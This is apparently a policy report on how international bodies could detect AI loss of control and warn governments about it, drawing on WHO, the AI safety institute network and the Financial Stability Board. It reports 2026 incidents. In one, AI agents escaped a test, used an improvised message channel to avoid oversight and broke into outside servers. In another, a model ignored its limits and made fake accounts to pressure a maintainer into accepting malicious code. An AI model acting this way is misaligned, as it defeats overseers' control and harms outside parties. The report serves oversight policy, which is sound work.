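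WHO learned of COVID-19 from a statement on the website of Wuhan's health authority rather than from an official notification. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided, and the Director-General waited another week to declare an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis for WHO's members, concluded in May 2021 that he could have declared one on 22 January. It found that the Regulations slowed WHO, and recommended letting WHO publish information without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice.

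But the same panel called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. A second review, by a committee on the Regulations, put more of the blame on states that had not complied with the existing rules. Both reviews can be right, since better rules would have saved about a week and governments then wasted several more.

WHO acted much faster in the 2026 emergency, which involves Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus. On 5 May it received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Laboratories confirmed the virus on 15 May (WHO, 2026). Two days later, the Director-General declared an emergency in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), without waiting for the Emergency Committee, which first met on 19 May.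 The rules allowed this because the governments concerned had agreed that it was an emergency.

By then the virus had been spreading for about three months, according to sequencing data in The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026). War and bad roads had kept health workers away, and the first 20 samples tested negative because the provincial laboratory used a standard test for the more common virus. In Uganda, by contrast, a hospital admitted an infected traveller on 11 May, and the government confirmed the case four days later.

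Despite the fast declaration, the epidemic had killed more than 2,640 people by 22 August and become the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. The Independent Panel pointed to fighting, unpaid health workers, distrust and money that was slow to reach the front line, rather than to the timing of the declaration. Clinical care had received about $750,000 of the $66.5 million it needed.

The three delays do not show steady progress. Between the 2014 and 2020 cases, WHO took almost a year to declare another Ebola outbreak, in eastern Congo, an emergency. It did so in July 2019, after its committee had advised against it three times. The cases show that the declaration is only one possible point of failure. WHO was slow to act on what it knew in 2014, governments were slow in 2020, and nobody noticed the virus for months in 2026. A body for loss of control could have an excellent procedure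 for declaring emergencies and still fail because nobody detects the event or responds to the warning.

### Amendments and a new treaty

Burci (2026) recalls in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* that the United States started the process of amending the Regulations after COVID-19. WHO's members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or at high risk of doing so. WHO decided that the 2026 outbreak did not qualify. The amendments also require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and require WHO to help states get fair access to vaccines and medicines.

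The amendments changed little about WHO's access to information. When a state refuses help, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states, a change from "may" in the earlier text. States did not give WHO the right to send investigators at short notice.

An amendment binds any state that does not object in time. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to object, and the amendments took effect on 19 September, less than 16 months after their adoption, for those that had not. According to South Centre (2025), a research body of developing countries, the United States and a few other countries formally rejected them, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health policy. South Centre called the rejections misguided. The recommendations WHO issues remain advice, so the text gives no basis for some opponents' fear that WHO could now order lockdowns.

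The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics, shows how much slower the usual route is. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025 without the United States taking part (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and states cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines that companies make from them. Joanne Liu, a member of the Independent Panel, called a treaty without the annex "a promise without delivery" (Liu, in *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu*). WHO (2026) reported that states were still negotiating the annex in July 2026.

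This favours a rule for AI under which silence counts as consent, at least for technical changes. But that rule worked at WHO only because states had already joined an organisation whose constitution allows it, so a new AI arrangement would need states' active consent at least once.

### What WHO lost when the United States left

President Trump began the US withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the process ended a year later, according to The Intercept (2026). WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed. Health Policy Watch reported that WHO does not regard the exit as legally binding because the United States gave notice but did not pay. In May 2026, members agreed to suspend US voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million remained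 unpaid (Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*). This sanction is weak because the United States no longer attends.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak showed that WHO had lost US cooperation and information about US spending, as well as the money from its traditionally biggest donor. Health Policy Watch's *US Support for Ebola Response is Unclear Amid Opaque Funds Disbursement* cites unnamed sources who said that US officials in Congo could not advise or work with WHO staff, and so sometimes ignored them in meetings. The United States said it had promised more than $512 million, more than any other donor. But the money does not appear on the tracker that WHO shares with Africa's public health agency, so the response's coordinators cannot tell what it covers.

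It is harder to show that the withdrawal delayed the discovery of the outbreak. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called that claim "simplistic" in Axios' *Ebola outbreak raises alarms about Trump's global health moves* (2026). But he thought that leaving WHO, dismantling the US aid agency and cutting his former agency's staff had together badly damaged global health. The State Department responded to similar criticism by saying that its reorganised efforts were "more aligned and effective".

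An AI body would lose more from a US withdrawal than WHO does. Epidemics can start anywhere, and WHO still receives reports from the countries where they begin. Most frontier AI developers are American, so the AI body would lose the government with legal authority over the companies most likely to cause an incident. The remaining members could report only the effects they experienced themselves.

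The lead body's founders could limit the damage when a government leaves by separating the duty to report from membership. The International Health Regulations are already open to states outside the WHO. A government that disliked the lead body's budget or politics could then leave it and keep exchanging warnings. This would not stop a government that objected to the reporting itself from leaving the reporting agreement too.

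### Four questions for AI

An AI version of Annex 2 could also start with events that states must always report, namely those in the annex to the model clause. For less clear cases, officials would ask:

1. Has the system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm outside its operator's own systems?
2. Has it got around a safeguard, or done something its developer cannot explain?
3. Has it reached computers in another country, or gained a way to reach them that nobody authorised?
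4. Are other states likely to need to protect themselves, for example by blocking a service or cancelling passwords?

Two yes answers would require a report within 24 hours. The annex would eventually have required a report on the Hugging Face breach anyway, so the test is more useful when applied to the earlier evidence.

| Question | 27 June, from OpenAI's records | 20 July, after OpenAI identified its agents |
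|---|---|---|
| Serious outside harm? | No, none was known | Yes, they had broken into production servers |
| Safeguard avoided or behaviour unexplained? | Yes, they were using an improvised message channel | Yes, they had escaped the test environment |
| Unauthorised reach across borders? | Yes, they had gone online without permission | Yes, for the same reason |
| Other states need protection? | No | Unclear, because the agents had also used other parties' exposed credentials |
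| Result | Report, with two yes answers | Report, with three yes answers |

Applying the test on 20 July would have gained almost nothing, because OpenAI told the public the next day. Applying it on 27 June could have produced a warning ten days before the main attack. But the staff on call that day thought the test already under way could safely continue, and people who think so may also persuade themselves not to answer yes. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents then compromised an internal software store in early July and caused an outage, which would have been another reason to apply the warning test.

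The time limit should therefore start when an employee or a monitoring tool first raises an alarm, rather than when somebody completes an assessment, as under the health rules. In the Medicare case, a 24-hour limit would have saved more than a week.

The test must also exclude some incidents. If an agent with permission to edit a customer's database deletes it by mistake, the harm may be serious, but the answers to the other three questions are probably no. If a model lies to its testers, only one answer is yes. Neither incident would need an international report, though national regulators might want to know about both.

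### Who holds the evidence

Many laboratories can test samples of a virus. When the laboratory in Ituri got negative results in May 2026, a national laboratory in Kinshasa tested further samples and found the virus. Uganda also identified it independently. No government could have kept the evidence to itself once people had carried the virus across the border.

When only the developer can run a model, much of the evidence about an incident stays inside that company, as it did with OpenAI's logs. The victim has some evidence too. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the agents got in, how they moved between the company's systems and which commands they ran. Such records can establish that an attack happened and help others block the next one, but they cannot show what instructions the agents had or how many others are still running. Anyone with enough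 computing power can test an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, but the logs of a particular incident still belong to whoever ran the model.

An AI developer that has to report an incident may also have caused it. Governments sometimes hide outbreaks to protect trade and tourism, but they seldom cause them. The long dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan shows how hard an inquiry becomes when the party with the records is also a suspect. A developer that reports an incident faces lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and its home government may want to protect it.

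Unofficial reports would therefore matter even more to an AI body than to WHO. They could come from victims, hosting companies, outside researchers and the developer's own staff. Under the health rules, WHO normally tells states where such a report came from, and may keep the source confidential only when it has good reason. An AI body should instead keep sources confidential unless it has good reason to disclose them, because the source may be an employee of the company under suspicion. The body would also need permission to warn other states before the home government had verified a report, because an AI agent can finish an attack in less time than the health rules give a state to assess a report and notify WHO. These warnings should be clearly labelled as unconfirmed, but some would be wrong and would harm companies unfairly.

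## How did the AI safety institute network change in 2025?

Whichever body handles warnings about escaped AI agents will need people who can test a frontier model and read an agent's logs. Several governments have hired such people for their AI safety institutes, and ten of these institutes and similar offices have worked together in the Network since November 2024. In 2025 Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names and shifted the institutes' focus to national security. The Network also dropped the word in December, but shifted its focus to the science of measurement. These separate decisions have affected research on loss of control differently.

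### From Seoul to San Francisco

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build the network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps they might take together, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, exchanging tests, and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents".

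The Network began work in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had signed it, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) described them as potential members, but neither joined separately from the EU. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out that China was absent, although it had attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023.

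The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), dated 21 November, describes the Network as "a forum" and its members as "technical organisations". It sets out four areas of work:

- Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI.
- Testing, including joint exercises and common best practices.
- Guidance on matters such as how to interpret test results.
- Inclusion of countries at every level of development.

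All four are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members committed to very little. The statement refers to "potential global risks" and is broad enough to allow research on loss of control, autonomous systems and human oversight, but it mentions none of these. It also omits incident monitoring, which the Seoul statement had suggested six months earlier.

At the launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on a different problem, synthetic content such as sexual images made with AI and faked voices used in fraud, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). NIST is the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

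### Britain and America rename their institutes

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which it shares with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

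This removed less of the institute's work than it seemed to. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the team had never centred on those subjects and that other parts of his department dealt with them. The press release gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns, but did not mention loss of control. On the day of the release, however, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the researchers wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

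The American change went further. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that an early draft of the plan kept the institute's duties largely the same. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

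CAISI's task list covers "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also has to compare American AI with adversaries' systems, and check those systems for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour. It has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list does not mention loss of control, but "such as" allows for other demonstrable risks, and an escaped agent has been one since at least July 2026.

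Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. That describes the new language well, but the US institute's security work predated the renaming. Just before the Network's launch, the Biden administration had created a task force in which the institute tested models with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others.

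The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

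### The Network drops "safety"

The Network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British institute announced the new name on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

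The official reasons for the new name were the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents good testing as a way to build public trust and so encourage people and businesses to adopt AI. It does not contain the word "risk" or mention national security. No official text links the new name to the American one, but the United States had already dropped the word "safety", and a neutral name probably made it easier for the Americans to stay.

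| Date | Change | Added | Left out or dropped | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul statement | Plan for a network | | Not mentioned |
| November 2024 | Mission statement | Four areas of work | Monitoring of incidents | Not mentioned |
| February 2025 | British renaming | Criminal misuse team, defence partners | Bias and free speech | In Kyle's speech only |
| June 2025 | American renaming | Assessing adversaries' AI, resisting foreign regulation | "Safety" in the name | Not mentioned |
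| December 2025 | Network's renaming | British coordinator, focus on measurement | "Safety" in the name, any mention of risk | Not mentioned |

### Joint tests and shared methods

The Network ran its first joint test before the launch. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts that are not in the text it is working from. NIST reported that small differences in method, and in how engineers had optimised the model to run, could affect the results. In an international warning system, two institutes could therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous only because they set up the test differently.

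Two more exercises followed in 2025. One tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages and found them generally somewhat weaker outside English. The other tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. None of the three exercises measured whether a model would try to escape its operators' control.

After San Diego, the Network turned to general rules for testing. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which members agreed. Evaluators should state what a test is for, for example, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, check transcripts for errors and report how uncertain the results are. The post also lists five questions that remained open:

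1. Should an evaluation start from a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm?
2. What should evaluators do first when time and money are short?
3. Which results and methods should they keep private?
4. How flexible should templates for their reports be?
5. How should they test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them?

Two of these bear directly on loss of control. Without a risk model, a government can't tell from a high autonomy score what might go wrong. An agent's chance of escaping also depends on its tools, permissions and monitoring, which a test of the AI model alone can miss.

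The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it explains how to define a test's purpose and choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and keep logs and fix faults. Three members also answered some of the open questions in papers of their own:

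- Singapore recommended testing systems in realistic environments and judging how they reach a result as well as the result itself.
- Canada argued for publishing as much as possible, but withholding details such as weapons-related data and successful ways around safeguards.
- France recommended deciding first which decision a test should inform, and starting with quick tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

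The Network took 20 months from its launch to produce this document, a reasonable pace for agreeing on scientific methods. But in the same month, agents got out of a test at OpenAI, and models in the British institute's own tests acted against outsiders. The document's four subjects do not include containing a model during a test. Members plan to work on agents next.

### What happened to research on loss of control

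In Britain this research grew after the renaming. According to techUK's (2025) summary, the institute's May 2025 research agenda included ways to maintain human oversight of autonomous systems. The institute's control team had also just published work on limiting the damage a misaligned AI system could do.

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic joined it, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project offers researchers up to £1 million each, plus computing power. The institute at one point put the total for grants at more than £15 million. By February 2026 the total exceeded £27 million, and the money supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to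 Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

About a fifth of that money, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. The contribution is small compared with OpenAI's budget and goes to outside researchers. Still, a safety institute responsible for the risk of loss of control would need rules about accepting money from companies it might have to name in a warning.

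The AI Security Institute has also studied its own failure to contain models during the July 2026 tests. It first published a report on how the incident happened. Its second report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 ignored the limits it had been given and created fake accounts to press a software maintainer to accept its malicious code.

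Much less is visible in the United States. CAISSI's page features a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which is relevant because the attack on Hugging Face began with an attempt to cheat, but it shows nothing like the Alignment Project. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running the centre as well. A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) put online in June would establish the centre by law, under yet another name.

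The security label did not determine what happened to this research. Britain openly adopted the label and expanded the work, while the American centre had little money, no stable leadership and a mandate that did not require the research.

### What the security framing brings

Governments usually fund national security more readily than research on distant harms, but a national security framing is not enough by itself to secure a large budget. Both institutes now work on national security, and one has eight times the budget of the other.

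Access to secret intelligence is a more certain benefit. Testers who work with spies and weapons scientists can learn what hostile states are attempting and check whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. Such access helps less with loss of control, because the most important evidence is usually in a developer's logs.

Companies cooperate with security-focused institutes. OpenAI, for example, called for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the American office since the Biden administration, when it was still a safety institute, so the name change did not cause their cooperation.

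The framing may also attract the attention of heads of government. The British institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In Washington, officials recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some people think this could bring the centre prominence and money, but critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

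### What it costs

Secrecy is the most serious drawback. Kyle said in Munich that Britain could not discuss the results of certain model tests publicly but would share them with allies. The British institute has still published a good deal, including the report on its own incident.

CAISI, the American centre, now publishes much less. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing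 where possible, because open findings help other researchers.

Despite the pause, CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report. If the centre publishes mainly on Chinese models, other governments will learn least about American models, which are more likely to cause a major incident. There are good reasons to withhold instructions for an attack, as Canada's paper notes. But the Network's members agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, and others can't do that without some information about it.

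The framing also favours work on the misuse of AI by enemies over work on AI that escapes its developer's control. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected that the British institute's new defence partnership would shift the institute's attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own weaknesses create risks. Some security work addresses both problems, since the hacking skills that make a model useful to a criminal also help an agent break out of a test. But testing whether a model can help somebody build a chemical weapon gives little evidence of whether it will obey an order to stop.

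Some members of the Network may learn less than others. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have established ways to exchange secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Kenya and Singapore are not in the alliance, so they would need separate arrangements to see classified results. If a warning depended on such results, it could reach Kenyan officials late or without the details they need.

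China has been absent from the Network since its launch, so the events of 2025 did not cause this. But Chinese officials would have more reason to distrust the Network now, because one member has written instructions to examine adversaries' AI for malicious behaviour. The British institute seems to have kept some contact with China. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China. The Network's new name may make such contact easier, since Chinese scientists can discuss how to measure an agent's abilities without endorsing anyone's security policy.

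### The Network's share of the five duties

The Network now performs part of the duty to watch. It helps its members test models in comparable ways, but it has no common system for collecting incident reports, which any broader remit would have to include.

The network also convenes people, mostly scientists and officials who meet at conferences planned months ahead. It has no procedure for calling ministers together overnight. Its founding texts don't require it to warn other states, step in when nobody else does or answer for a failure. After the British institute's incident in July 2026, neither the Seoul statement nor the mission statement obliged the institute to tell the other nine members.

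## Could the network take on loss of control?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed to work only "in line with our mandates", so each member does as much as its own government wants. Governments could oblige the Network to take on loss of control by giving it a written remit.

A remit would require the Network to deal with loss of control, so a short-staffed member could not drop it in favour of easier tests. It would also make the work permanent, whereas the joint tests so far have been separate exercises. Deadlines would let outsiders see when the Network was late, and a reporting line would bring its findings to ministers, who can give orders that testers can't. A secretariat could be reached when a member's office was closed.

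None of this would have legal force by itself. The Financial Stability Board is the best evidence of what such an arrangement can achieve.

### How a forum became the Financial Stability Board

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after financial crises in Asia and Russia. Officials from finance ministries, central banks and regulators usually met there twice a year to discuss weaknesses in the financial system. The forum had a small secretariat, but its members had made few commitments to each other.

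In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, G20 leaders met in Washington and asked the Financial Stability Forum to admit large emerging economies. China, India, Brazil and others joined in March 2009. On 2 April, at a summit in London, the leaders replaced the forum with the Financial Stability Board. They endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh that September. The change took ten months, but the board did not become a legal entity, as an association under Swiss law, until 2013.

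Under the charter, the board looks for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates regulators and helps them plan for the failure of large international banks. It also runs early warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund. Members promise to keep their financial sectors stable and open, to apply international standards and to let other members review them. But the charter creates no legal obligations.

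The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, hosts the board in Basel and pays most of its costs. The secretariat has a few dozen staff, many on loan from members. While they work there, they owe their duty to the board alone. The board makes decisions by consensus of its members, which come from 24 countries and territories and the EU.

A peer review covers either one country or one subject across all members. The authorities under review answer a questionnaire, and a team of experts from other members drafts a report with the secretariat's help. A committee of members then questions the authorities about the draft, and the board approves and publishes the final version. The United States went through this in 2013 and China in 2015.

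The board has achieved a good deal without legal force. Since 2011 it has published a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. In 2015 it agreed how much special debt those banks should also hold, so that investors bear the losses if one fails. Members have since written that requirement into their own rules.

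The board's record in emergencies is weaker. When Credit Suisse, a bank on the list, collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up but instead arranged a takeover backed by public money. The board could only review that decision afterwards. Its reviews do not guarantee that members comply either, and in October 2025 it found significant gaps in how they had applied its recommendations on crypto-assets.

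The board is therefore a good precedent for common standards and public reports, but a weaker one for raising an alarm overnight. It also has the advantage that its members include the central banks and regulators that can order a bank to act, whereas most members of the Network can only ask an AI company for help.

### A draft remit

The remit below uses the same annex of reportable events as the model clause.

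> The Network is responsible for detecting and assessing loss of control of AI systems and for warning governments about it. A permanent secretariat will keep a contact point open at all hours. Within six months, members will agree on tests for early signs of loss of control, such as attempts to evade monitoring, copy a model to another server or resist shutdown. At least two members will run these tests on every new frontier model they can obtain. Members will ask developers to report any event listed in the annex within 24 hours of the first alarm, and will pass every report, whoever made it, to the secretariat within six hours. The same applies to events in members' own tests. Within 72 hours of receiving a report, experts from at least three members will write down what happened, what they do not know and how others can protect themselves. The institute of the developer's home country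 may take part but may not lead. The head of the secretariat will decide whether to warn governments, including those outside the Network, and does not need members' consent. The head may issue a warning before the assessment if it is marked as unconfirmed. Each year, the secretariat will publish a report of the test results, the number of incidents, every missed deadline and the names of companies that refused access, and will present it to the leaders who granted this remit.

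Members could start on all five tasks under present law, but for most of them they would soon need new powers.

| Task | Possible now | New powers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Yes, on open-weight models and those that companies provide. The EU's AI Office can also demand access | A right of access outside the EU, and one for unreleased models everywhere |
| Incident channel | Partly, because most developers' reports would be voluntary | A legal duty on companies to report, and permission to send their reports abroad |
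| Joint assessment | Yes, with public evidence and any logs that victims or companies hand over | A right to see the developer's logs |
| Alert | Yes, without company secrets or classified material | Permission to include such material when other countries need it |
| Yearly report | Yes | None, if it leaves out trade secrets |

The law limits what members can share with each other. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have signed confidentiality arrangements, but the British and American institutes are not regulators, so they may not qualify. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. Members could overcome some of these limits by asking companies to agree in advance that their incident reports may go to the whole Network.

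A new law can also require reports from the target of an attack but not from the company whose AI agent carried it out. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has not yet passed, would require data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A British data centre would have to report an attack by an escaped agent, but the bill's reporting rule is not aimed at the company that lost control of the agent.

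The shared tests could also reassure people too much. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the British institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. When a system passes, the Network should therefore say only that the tests found no problem, and never certify the system as safe.

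If the remit had been in force when Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July 2026, the joint assessment would have been due on 19 July, the day before OpenAI identified its agents. By then, the experts could have told others how to recognise the intruder, but probably not where it came from. So the deadline leaves enough time to advise others on protecting themselves, but not to explain the incident fully.

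### Who could grant the remit?

The members could take on loss of control themselves through a joint statement, which is how they launched the Network. This would be the quickest way and would be enough for the shared tests and the yearly report. But the head of a testing office cannot promise that ministers will act on an alert or that parliament will make companies report. The founding statement also has no voting rule, so one reluctant member could probably hold up the rest.

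A group of willing leaders could give the remit more authority by backing it, as leaders backed the plan for a network in Seoul in 2024. Many of them have already asked for something similar. The September appeal for control of frontier AI urged governments to share reports of serious incidents and UN members to build on existing mechanisms, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). At least five of the Network's ten members were among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore. Britain, France, Japan and the United States did not sign. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, knows the precedent of the Financial Stability Board well because he chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

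Britain has also shown interest in this kind of coalition. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help such countries cooperate.

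The G20 could do for the Network what it did for the Financial Stability Forum. Britain takes over the presidency from the United States at the Miami summit, which Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He hopes to follow the model Brown used for finance, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis.

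On 30 November Burnham proposed that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. Its four "guardrails", as listed by the Prime Minister's Office, are:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

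Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts could perhaps work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also asked the AI Security Institute to publish proposed international standards before Miami and offered its expertise to other countries.

The guardrails do not name an office that should receive the incident reports or choose the experts. The leaders could fill that gap in two sentences: "We ask the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to assess and warn of loss of control, under the attached remit. It will report to us every year."

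Going through the G20 would put the Network's findings before the American, Chinese and Indian leaders at the same time. It would also suit Britain's plan, which Enikos reports will start with winning agreement on technical standards. Two of the Network's members, Kenya and Singapore, do not belong to the G20, but this need not exclude them, since Singapore sits on the Financial Stability Board without being a G20 member.

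Reaching agreement will be much harder, since the G20 works by consensus. Britain needs American support, as Chatham House accepts, but a White House official has already announced that the US will press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026) in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported that the G20 reached a consensus in September on principles for emerging technologies, but these were meant to speed up innovation and investment. Turobov (2025) is more hopeful about the group. His team examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that those on AI governance never used the language of a race or rivalry. That may show real cooperation, but diplomats also tend to leave out whatever they cannot agree on.

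In 2009 leaders acted because a crisis had already hurt all of them. The AI incidents of 2026 have caused far less damage, so the G20 may well postpone the question or agree only on principles. The network's members have good reason not to wait. They could adopt the parts that need no new powers in a statement early in 2027 and ask the G20 to endorse and extend them later. The Financial Stability Forum also acted first, admitting its new members a few weeks before the London summit.

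### Would Washington agree?

A few hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, President Trump said there that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", Hits Radio reported. Even China's leader, Xi Jinping, takes a different position from Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). In October, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

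The draft remit addresses part of the American objection. It would not create a new body or give anyone power over a company, and the United States was still a member of the Network when it met in July. American policy may also be less settled than Trump's speeches suggest. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described divisions within the administration, and Burnham credited Trump with the word "guardrails". But the White House would probably object most to having no veto over an alert about an American company.

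If Washington refused, the other nine members could still adopt the remit and test any model on the European market, but they would be less likely to learn of an escape before the agent did damage abroad. The Financial Stability Board precedent gives little guidance on this case because every major financial centre belonged to the board when it began.

China's absence is a smaller obstacle to starting work. The Financial Stability Forum had existed for ten years when mainland China joined in 2009. Under the draft, Chinese officials would receive the Network's alerts from the first day but would have no duty to send any.

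### Unequal members and the cost of speaking out

Few members could assess an escaped agent within three days. After the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April, Kendall said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters. The remit allows for this gap in ability by requiring only three members for each assessment. Smaller offices could collect reports, pass on alerts and help with tests in their own languages.

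But the same two or three institutes would then write nearly every assessment, and the Network could become, in practice, a British service. That would be especially awkward after an incident in the British institute's own tests. The Financial Stability Board also gives large members more weight, with up to three seats each, but its secretariat works for all members. The Network's secretariat would need a few technical experts of its own to do the same.

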